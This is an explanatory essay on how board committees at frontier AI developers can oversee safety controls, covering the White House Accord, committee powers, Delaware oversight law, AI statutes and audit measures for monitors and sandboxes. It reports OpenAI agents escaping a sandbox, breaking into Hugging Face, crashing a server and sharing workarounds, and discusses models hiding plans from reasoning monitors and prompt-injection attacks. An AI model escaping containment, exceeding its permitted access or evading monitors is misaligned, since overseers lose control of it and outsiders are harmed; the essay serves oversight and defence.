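# What board committees need from AI safety reporting to oversee controls in practice

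## What the committee oversees and who reports to it

Board oversight of AI safety is the part of corporate governance in which directors supervise the safeguards on the AI models their company builds. It matters most at frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Those models can write software, operate other programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they can do damage if a customer misuses them or if they do something their developers never intended. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies promised the White House that a committee of each company's board would oversee the safeguards. Directors on such a committee usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year, so they learn most of what they know about a safeguard from other people.

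### Boards, managers and controls

A company's owners, or another body with the right to do so, elect a board of directors to govern it. The directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and answer for the company's conduct. Management means the executives and their staff, who train the models, set up the safeguards, read the alerts and decide from day to day how to respond. The chief executive often sits on the board as well.

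An independent director has no tie of that kind. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted a fairly standard definition in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), who had the power to object to its planned restructuring. Independent directors may not be employees or members of management, and they may have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a director meets the second requirement, which leaves some room for dispute. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, objects that OpenAI has since appointed two directors who run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

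A full board has to deal with money, strategy and senior appointments, so it delegates defined parts of its work to small committees of directors, such as those for audit, pay and nominations. How much authority it delegates varies widely. A committee may only read reports and advise the other directors. A stronger committee is entitled to information that management would not otherwise send it, or can approve or refuse certain decisions, and the strongest can order management to stop an activity. Committees with nearly the same name can therefore have very different powers, and directors need to know which powers their own committee has.

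A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a specified harm. Three examples will do for most purposes:

- A monitor on model activity is software, often another AI model, that reads what a model does and sometimes the reasoning it writes out along the way. It flags suspicious steps so that a person can look at them.
- A restriction on internet access keeps a model inside a sealed computing environment, which engineers call a sandbox, from which it can reach few outside addresses or none.
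- An approval step before release obliges named people to review the test results and agree before customers can use the model.

These three controls fail in different ways, as OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows. Not For Private Gain recounts how OpenAI's models, during tests of their hacking ability, escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The restriction on internet access was in place but failed. OpenAI also had monitors that read the models' reasoning, but it has acknowledged that they did not run on those tests. The approval step did not apply because the tests involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A June report that the company used sandboxes, monitors and release reviews would have been true but close to useless to a director.

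### The White House Accord

The promise about board committees comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day. Trump published the Accord on Truth Social, his social network, as one page of text and a page of signatures.

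The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and two executives of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign.

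The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes as follows:

1. Controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats get particular attention. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
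2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls, the monitoring and the detection operate as intended, and that somebody remedies the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board. Its directors oversee the whole arrangement, receive reports from the people who run the controls, from the internal team and from the outsider, and ensure that the company remedies the problems.

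The committee should hear about the same controls from three groups. The staff who run a monitor know it best and have the most reason to think well of it. Outside auditors have less to lose from reporting a problem, but they also see less. Directors presumably benefit in large part from comparing the accounts, and the comparison is less useful if the internal team and the auditors both work from figures that management picked.

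None of this is law. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and said that the companies understood they had to police themselves, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories said only that it might make sense over time to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), places the Accord in a series of voluntary arrangements that includes the commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. The firm also notes an unresolved issue in the wording, which refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models but a great many deploy them, and it is unclear whether the deployers will adopt the Accord.

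The lack of a common auditor or a single testing method matters more to directors in practice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories settled on neither and agreed instead to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Until they do, six committees could receive six reports on "whether the controls work" in which that phrase has six different meanings.

Two months later, on 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The White House then issued a statement, reported by CNA, that set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls that monitor the alignment of its models. By 31 January 2027 the signatories were to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board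 committees has the same deadline but is worded more softly, in that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the Accord.

The order of these deadlines limits what a first meeting can achieve. A company that uses all the time allowed will have had its auditor for one month and will have finished its minimum standards on the day the committee meets. Nobody could yet have tested the controls against those standards over any useful period. The stated purpose of the meeting is also narrower than the fourth layer of the Accord. On a plain reading, a company complies once it has controls, a team, an auditor and a committee, and the directors could easily confirm all four without learning whether any of the controls worked.

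### The committees that exist

Two of the six signatories have publicly identified a board committee with safety in its name. OpenAI's is older and much better documented. OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company under Delaware law that must weigh a public purpose alongside its investors' interests.) The Foundation controls the business. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so it is outside the company whose models it oversees.

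That would leave it with little power over the company if the memorandum with the California Attorney General did not spell out several rights:

- The committee oversees and reviews the safety and security processes behind the development and deployment of models, under a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
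- The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all meetings of its board and that board's committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything further that they get about the safety and security of AI.

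When deciding on safety and security, the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The company's own directors must follow the same rule on these questions.

On paper, this is about as much as a board could delegate, but not all of the documents are public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the 2024 resolution and the relevant contract language, and complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The committee's right of approval covers only what that phrase covers. If the phrase covers only releases, the committee cannot veto how the company tests a model it keeps in-house, which is where the trouble of summer 2026 began.

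Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the committee had four members and named one other, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. Paul Christiano has since joined, according to an announcement by the OpenAI Foundation. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His arrival probably also meets a condition of the restructuring OpenAI completed in late October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to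 be off the company's board within a year. In September 2026, before that deadline, Kolter was still the only one. Christiano will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second.

Anthropic has a single board, which includes a Safety and Risk Committee. The company disclosed the committee in the prospectus it filed in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public. A Reuters report carried by KSL lists the members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither has a management role at Anthropic. The report does not describe the committee's powers, so it is unclear from the report whether the committee can stop a release, as OpenAI's can.

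Anthropic lists seven directors, a majority of them chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with no financial stake in the company. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters through a single special share. The Trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's rules on independence. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee, but the Safety and Risk Committee has no executives on it.

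| Committee | Board it belongs to | Members named publicly | Formal mandate | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano; Paul Nakasone as of November 2025 | Oversee safety and security in model development and deployment; approve company actions in that field; require mitigations, including a halt to a release | California Attorney General; OpenAI Foundation; O'Brien |
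| Safety and Risk Committee (Anthropic) | Anthropic, a public benefit corporation | Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell | Reuters' account of the prospectus gives none | KSL |

CNA's account of the December statement names no committee for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX, and gives only the target date that all six companies share. The California memorandum requires OpenAI's company board to have an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, so either that committee or the Safety and Security Committee might serve as the one the Accord describes. The choice matters because only the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

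### Three questions for every report

These committees are small, and their members are busy. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and Anthropic's committee has two members. Directors in that position cannot usefully inspect a sandbox themselves, but they can ask management, the internal team and the outside auditor the same three questions and check whether the answers agree.

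The committee needs to know whether the controls worked, as well as whether they exist. For a restriction on internet access, that would mean knowing whether it was switched on for every test in the period and whether it stopped the attempts it should have stopped.

To see where controls failed, directors need the findings, which are recorded cases in which a control was missing, badly designed or did not operate. The findings should include cases where no harm followed, since luck may be the only difference between those and the cases where it did.

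The committee needs to know what management fixed. Remediation means correcting both a finding and its cause, but a report can easily present a fix to the finding alone as full remediation. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server during their unauthorised activity. The company patched the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened after that.

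## What the law expects directors to know

Signing the Accord created no legal duties, but the directors of the companies involved already had some. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe them. Over three decades, Delaware judges have developed a duty of oversight. The duty is fairly limited, but directors must try to make sure they will hear about serious safety problems. Newer laws on frontier AI give the companies further duties but require very little reporting to the board.

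### The duty of oversight

The duty goes back to *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). William Allen, who then headed Delaware's business court as chancellor, had to decide whether to approve the settlement of a suit against the directors of a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state law. He found that the directors appeared to have followed procedures to inform themselves. His opinion mattered because he also wrote that any board should judge in good faith that its company's reporting system is designed well enough to bring it the right information in time, as a matter of ordinary operations.

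Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty if they do either of two things:

- They utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention.

The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank had paid $50 million after employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, but the board had put a compliance programme in place and received periodic reports on it.

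Either kind of breach requires bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

The procedure also makes it hard for plaintiffs to sue. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) only if they show, with specific facts, that most of the directors could not judge the matter fairly. They must do this before the court orders the other side to hand over its files. One way is to show that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. At that stage the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. The accounts of Blue Bell and Boeing below are therefore what stockholders alleged, often from the companies' own documents,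 and no court has found them proven at trial.

### What two boards did not hear

Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) noted that the board had no committee overseeing food safety, no regular time set aside for the subject at full board meetings, and no protocol requiring management to send it food safety reports.

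Management knew that inspectors had reported dripping condensation, dirty equipment and other faults at the plants since 2009. It also knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the minutes, the directors heard in April 2014 of "a good report" from a state environmental regulator and in September that a sanitation audit "went well". On 13 February 2015 the company learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products, but the board did not discuss this when it met six days later.

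Boeing's board was larger and had far more elaborate oversight structures. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, described five standing committees, an annual process for ranking the company's risks and an internal audit group, none of which was responsible for overseeing aeroplane safety. From the start of the 737 MAX's development until its grounding, the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the aircraft. An internal Safety Review Board handled engineers' concerns but had no way to report to the directors.

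The 737 MAX carried software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor registered too steep an angle. Boeing had found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and then assumed that pilots would respond in four. A warning light for a faulty sensor did not work on at least 80% of the aircraft delivered. After the first crash, in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own assessment was consistent with that estimate.

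The board heard none of this from management. A week after the crash, the chief executive sent the directors half a page in which he concluded that the fleet was safe and did not mention the software. The first board call about the crash was optional, and there are no minutes of it. At the two-day December meeting, the directors had five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. In February 2019 they formally put off any investigation until the regulators had finished. The second crash came two weeks later, bringing the deaths to 346.

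### Why the claims survived

Blue Bell's directors had won in the lower court. The company followed most of the regulations, used an outside laboratory and had managers who regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought the plaintiff was really complaining that the monitoring had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine wrote that compliance with routine regulation showed at most that management was following standard rules, and did not suggest that the board had any way to monitor food safety. The operational briefings did not help the directors either, because management discusses operations at nearly every board meeting of every company, and if that were enough, no board could ever breach the duty.

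Boeing's directors made similar arguments. They pointed to slides that listed safety as an "enduring value", to visits to the factories and to updates on the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn answered that the board had followed certification to track production schedules and revenue. Management chose when to write to the board and what to include, and the directors accepted what they received.

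She also let the stockholders proceed on the second kind of breach, in which directors ignore a warning. The directors had read newspaper articles about the first crash and its suspected cause, so they needed no internal system to learn of them. After the second crash, a director named Arthur Collins proposed in an email that the board spend a whole meeting on quality, and recalled that another board he had served on began every meeting with product safety. The email was unusually direct evidence of bad faith because it suggested that directors knew what they should have been doing. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

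### From aircraft to AI models

No great leap takes a lawyer from these cases to frontier AI, but the argument has three premises and they are not equally secure.

The first premise is that model safety is central to the business. This is hard to dispute for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both depend on selling access to their models. Blue Bell made essentially one product, but aeroplane safety counted as "mission critical" for Boeing even though commercial aircraft brought in only 61.7% of its revenue in 2017. The premise is weaker for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, and for Nvidia, which sells chips.

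The law also already regulated food and aircraft safety, but it did not regulate model safety until recently. This matters because claims about business risk alone have been less successful. As Strine noted, a Delaware court dismissed the suit against Citigroup's directors even though the bank had lost billions on subprime mortgages. The statutes described below make the objection that model safety is only a business risk much weaker. A developer that fails to run a control it has promised under California law may now be breaking that law, and the core of directors' oversight duty is making sure that the company obeys the law.

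The second premise is that the board must therefore make a good-faith effort to be informed. Courts have already applied *Marchand* to a biopharmaceutical company's regulatory compliance and to an auto parts company's financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*. *AI in the Boardroom*, a memo from the law firm Fenwick & West (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), argues that AI oversight "may follow this trend", particularly where AI is critical to the company. It relies on *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), in which the court wrote that corporate governance must evolve along with the law on cybersecurity. The court still dismissed the claim, so the case supports the principle but is less useful to a future plaintiff. The duty also applies to private companies such as Blue Bell, as Foley's *Delaware Supreme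 Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out.

The third premise, that routine business briefings do not count, applies almost unchanged to AI. A slide showing that a model has passed its release review is like an update on FAA certification. Directors learn from it that the launch is on schedule but may learn nothing about whether the safeguards worked.

A developer with a safety committee that meets regularly and receives required reports has probably answered the charge that it had no oversight system at all, but it is more exposed to the charge of ignoring warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face was public, like the first 737 MAX crash, so OpenAI's directors cannot say they did not know of it. If something similar happened again, a court would want to know what the directors asked for after the first incident. Frontier developers also use AI to detect risks.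 Directors of companies that do so may breach their duty by ignoring evidence that the detection system itself is failing to raise problems, according to Bafus and colleagues, who suggest checking what the system escalates against what auditors and regulators have found.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, including a duty to pass serious warnings upwards.

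### Where the duty runs out

The bad-faith requirement protects nearly all directors who make some real effort. Strine said explicitly that the court was not examining how well a board's system had worked. The plaintiffs in a General Motors case lost, even though people had died, because the company had a system for reporting risk to the board and they argued only that it should have been better. So a committee could meet every quarter, receive a report that measures the wrong things and be quite safe from liability. Because the law only leads boards to have a reporting system, directors have to demand a useful one themselves.

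A second limit is that a derivative suit compensates the company, so it is poorly suited to harms the company never has to pay for. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but explained that corporate law also recognises the company and its stockholders as victims. Boeing lost billions of dollars, so both groups were harmed, but an AI failure may hurt outsiders without a matching loss to the developer. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on people who own no shares in the developer, and the developer's own loss depends on whether anyone fines it, sues it or stops buying from it.

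Some developers are also incorporated outside Delaware. SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to bar derivative suits by stockholders who own less than a set share of the stock, up to 3%. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a 3% threshold would leave very few stockholders able to bring such a suit.

### What public benefit status changes

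OpenAI's company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. This lets directors spend money on safety that stockholders would rather keep, but it doesn't give the affected people a right to sue. Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The duty of oversight is the same as at any other corporation, though a charter that names safe AI as a purpose makes it harder to argue that safety was a side issue.

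OpenAI goes further by promising the California Attorney General that its directors will consider only the mission on safety and security questions. A director who agreed to leave a monitor switched off during tests could not defend the choice by citing cost or a competitor's launch date. But the promise is to the Attorney General, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no stockholders to bring a derivative suit. If the committee's members failed badly, the attorneys general of California and Delaware would be best placed to act.

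### What AI laws require

Corporate law does not require a developer to have a safety committee. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) examines OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and proposes amending corporate law to require AI startups to create one. The statutes legislators have passed deal mainly with what the company must publish or tell the government.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and its use of outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition of such an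 incident depends on people being hurt, so a sandbox failure that injured nobody could easily fall outside it.

One provision of SB 53 does require reporting to directors. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, that director does not receive the report. Boeing lacked such a channel, which is valuable because management does not choose its contents. But it carries only what employees decide to report, so directors cannot treat a quarter without reports as evidence that the controls worked.

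The European Union's AI Act requires the providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from those models. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter is the most specific of these texts about boards. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities:

- Oversight of the whole risk process. A company can satisfy the Code by giving this to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee.
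- Ownership of particular risks, which goes to executives.
- Support and monitoring, under an executive who does not also run the business activities that create the risk.
- Assurance about whether the process is adequate, which goes to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body.

The fourth of these requires someone to give the directors, or a body acting for them, a view of whether the safeguards are adequate. The Code does not specify what that view should contain. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, and for serious incidents to be reported to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

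New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Neither duty requires anyone to inform the directors. If Illinois's SB 315, or any later state law, names only the developer and not its directors, a company can file every report on time without its board seeing one.

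A committee can close that gap cheaply by requiring management to send it a copy of everything that goes to a regulator.

### Board papers as evidence

Stockholders who suspect a failure of oversight usually begin by asking for documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets them inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose before they sue. The plaintiff in *Marchand* used Blue Bell's minutes to show what the directors had not discussed. Boeing's stockholders received more than 44,100 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages. Because the production was so large, Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that any evidence in the directors' favour missing from it did not exist.

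Law firms concluded that boards should document their oversight. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) read *Marchand* as a warning to document the board's deliberations adequately. Weil Gotshal (2021) thought the most important lesson of the Boeing decision for litigation might be to record safety oversight in a form the company can hand to stockholders.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the inspection right to a defined list of formal records, including the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. The list generally excludes emails. A court can order substitutes if the company has no minutes, and can order further documents if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. Collins's email would probably be harder to obtain today. But a court could still order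 other records where minutes are missing, as they are for Boeing's optional call.

Under the amendment, a safety report that a committee notes without making a decision is arguably not material provided in connection with an action. A company could therefore try to keep an awkward report from stockholders by presenting it for information only. That would be risky, because stockholders would still get the minutes, which would contain little to suggest that anyone had dealt with the problem. If they sued and the case survived a motion to dismiss, they could obtain the report and related emails in discovery.

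All this may make reports more candid, but that is less clear than the law firms' advice implies. People who write for a committee know that a plaintiff may read their words, and a frank sentence about a failed control could help the plaintiff's case. Bafus and colleagues warn that directors may censor themselves if an AI tool transcribes the meeting and attaches their names to their remarks. They also note that material stored in such tools may be open to discovery. Some companies will deliver bad news orally or through lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will protect it. Directors then have fewer written records to compare across quarters or show a court.

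Even so, the two judgments give directors more reason to write things down than to avoid it. Blue Bell's directors were in trouble because their minutes contained almost nothing on food safety, and Boeing's because they did not question cheerful updates. A written warning becomes dangerous to directors mainly when they do nothing about it. Suppose directors read in a committee paper that a monitor did not run on a set of hacking tests. That paper is a plaintiff's best exhibit if the minutes show no response, but it is probably the directors' best defence if the minutes show that they asked why, set a date for the repair and followed up at the next meeting.

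## What it means to say that a control worked

A committee paper that calls a monitor "effective" could be making any of four claims:

- The control exists. The company has built the monitor, and somebody is responsible for it.
- It is well designed. If it ran as intended, it would flag the behaviour it is there to flag.
- It ran on the activity that mattered, throughout the period.
- It achieved its purpose. A model did something harmful or tried to, the monitor flagged it, and somebody stopped it in time.

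Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. Management can prove that a control exists by showing it to someone. The last claim is much harder to prove, because the best evidence comes from events that everyone hopes to avoid. In a quarter when nothing harmful happens, an excellent monitor, a poor one and one that is switched off all produce zero true alarms.

### How auditors test a control

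Financial auditors have worked on the two middle claims for decades. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of listed companies. Under its standard on controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, auditors test design and operation separately.

A control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or detect a serious error or fraud when competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it operates as designed and the people performing it have that competence and authority. For example, if a rule requires a second manager to sign every large payment, an auditor testing the design would ask whether that manager sees enough to spot a false invoice. To test operation, the auditor would pick payments from across the year and look for the signatures.

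The standard ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough alone to show that a control is effective. This ranking also applies well to AI. An executive's assurance to directors that the monitor works is the weakest kind of evidence, and logs showing when it ran are stronger. The strongest evidence comes from a test in which someone plants a known bad action and checks whether the monitor flags it.

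Tests of a control give more evidence when they are spread over a longer period or done close to the date of the report. An auditor who tested a control in the spring and reports on its state in December has to consider what may have changed since. Auditors also vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them. When they find a weakness, they judge its severity by what it could have let through, whether or not anything got through.

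### Where the analogy breaks

An auditor can usually judge a control's design by following one transaction through the company's systems and asking questions along the way. This works because a person can reason about what a control such as a second signature will catch. Nobody can work out what an AI monitor will miss by reading through it, so even the claim that it is well designed depends on test results.

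The PCAOB also treats automated controls as generally lower risk than manual ones, provided that the company's general computer controls are sound. Accounting software that adds up an invoice correctly today will do so tomorrow, but a monitor that is itself an AI model may flag an action in one transcript and pass a similar action in another. Its performance also depends on the model it watches, which the company may replace within months, so the monitor can get worse even if nobody changes it.

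A more basic difficulty is that companies have no full record of harmful model actions, whereas auditors can check recorded payments against bank statements. Recall is the share of harmful events that a monitor flags among those it sees, so measuring it requires knowing how many harmful events it saw. In practice, engineers plant harmful cases or use ones they found by other means, so a recall of 95% means that the monitor flagged 95% of the cases somebody thought of or happened to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

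Auditors also aim for reasonable assurance, so a control can count as effective even if it sometimes fails. That standard seems right for a monitor with other safeguards behind it, but less suitable for a sandbox around a model that can hack, because a single escape may cause the harm the sandbox is meant to prevent.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers choose "key control indicators", measurable signals that stand in for how well a safeguard works, and set a threshold for each one. Once a model reaches a given level of risk, the safeguard must meet the matching threshold. The indicator is still only a proxy, but if management sets the threshold in advance, it cannot look at a recall of 80% afterwards and decide that 80% was the goal.

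### Coverage and recall

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity on which a control is actually running. A report that gives recall without coverage can mislead badly. Suppose a monitor has 95% recall and runs on 70% of activity. If harmful events are spread evenly, it catches 0.95 × 0.70 of them, or about 66%. If they are not, the calculation has to use the share of harmful events that fall within the monitored activity:

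| Share of harmful events in the monitored 70% of activity | Share of all harmful events caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 70% (spread evenly) | 66.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 0% | 0% |

The lower rows are plausible. Companies tend to install monitors first where they expect trouble, and they may relax safeguards when testing dangerous abilities. People who want to misuse a model will also look for places where nobody is watching. A committee should probably assume clustering until somebody shows otherwise.

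The same arithmetic helps with spending decisions. With an even spread, raising recall from 95% to 99% increases the overall catch rate only from 66.5% to 69.3%, while extending the monitor to all activity increases it to 95% if recall stays at 95%.

Directors should also ask what the 70% is a share of. A company could monitor 99% of conversations and still miss most of the long runs in which a model works alone for days, if those runs are few but use a lot of computing time.

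A monitor can easily raise its recall by flagging more runs, so the report also needs a false-alarm rate. If 100 of a million runs are harmful, a monitor with 95% recall that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs will produce 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, and tired staff may well dismiss the real ones along with the false.

An accurate alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a security tool that flagged suspicious network scanning in June 2026. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test in which agents were using a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The tool covered the activity and detected it, but the control as a whole did not achieve its purpose.

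### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers attack a sandbox 300 times and never get out. How bad could the sandbox still be?

If a control's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that record can be found by setting this chance at 5% and solving for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

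If a sandbox passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. A sandbox that failed once in every hundred attempts would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of passing all 300. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

One failure in n tests raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the control's failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests. This gives management a reason to blame the failure on the test set-up and report only the other 299 tests. Sometimes that explanation will be correct, but the committee should see both the failure and the explanation.

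These bounds are more worrying given how many times a control has to work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied OpenAI's agents for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's July hacking tests had launched tens of thousands of agents. Over 10,000 runs, a control with a 1% failure rate would fail about 100 times.

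### Adversaries and shared failures

The rule of three applies only when tests are independent and resemble the conditions in which the control will be used. Safety tests often meet neither requirement. Three hundred versions of one attack are closer to one test than to 300 independent tests. Random variation also doesn't reproduce the behavior of a determined adversary, who looks for inputs that make the control fail and builds on attempts that nearly worked. Against such an adversary, the average failure rate on inputs the testers chose is not very informative. It matters more whether any input makes the control fail, and how much work it takes to find one.

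Developers can test for this to some extent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's current flagship model, includes tests against automated attackers that adjust after each answer. OpenAI allows the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material it was reading, up from 96.23%. This is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent and each had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 330 tries. An attacker who learned from each failure would presumably need fewer.

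No human attacker is necessary either. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents from one another in July, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Once one agent had found a way around a restriction, others could copy it, so the runs were closer to one long attempt by a very large team than to 1,200 independent trials of the sandbox.

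Assuming independence is just as risky when a company estimates how well several controls work together. Two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful events will together miss only 0.25% if their misses are unrelated. But if both read a model's written reasoning and the model leaves its plan out, both may miss the same event. OpenAI's agents used one internal service, a store of software packages, both to communicate with each other and to reach the internet, so a weakness there undermined two separate restrictions. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

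### The monitoring gap at OpenAI

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is a hard case for judging whether a control worked. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), the company wrote that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox that the agents escaped. Its monitors of models' reasoning had not run on the tests involved in the incident, but OpenAI found them "very effective" when it later tried them on activity from the incident.

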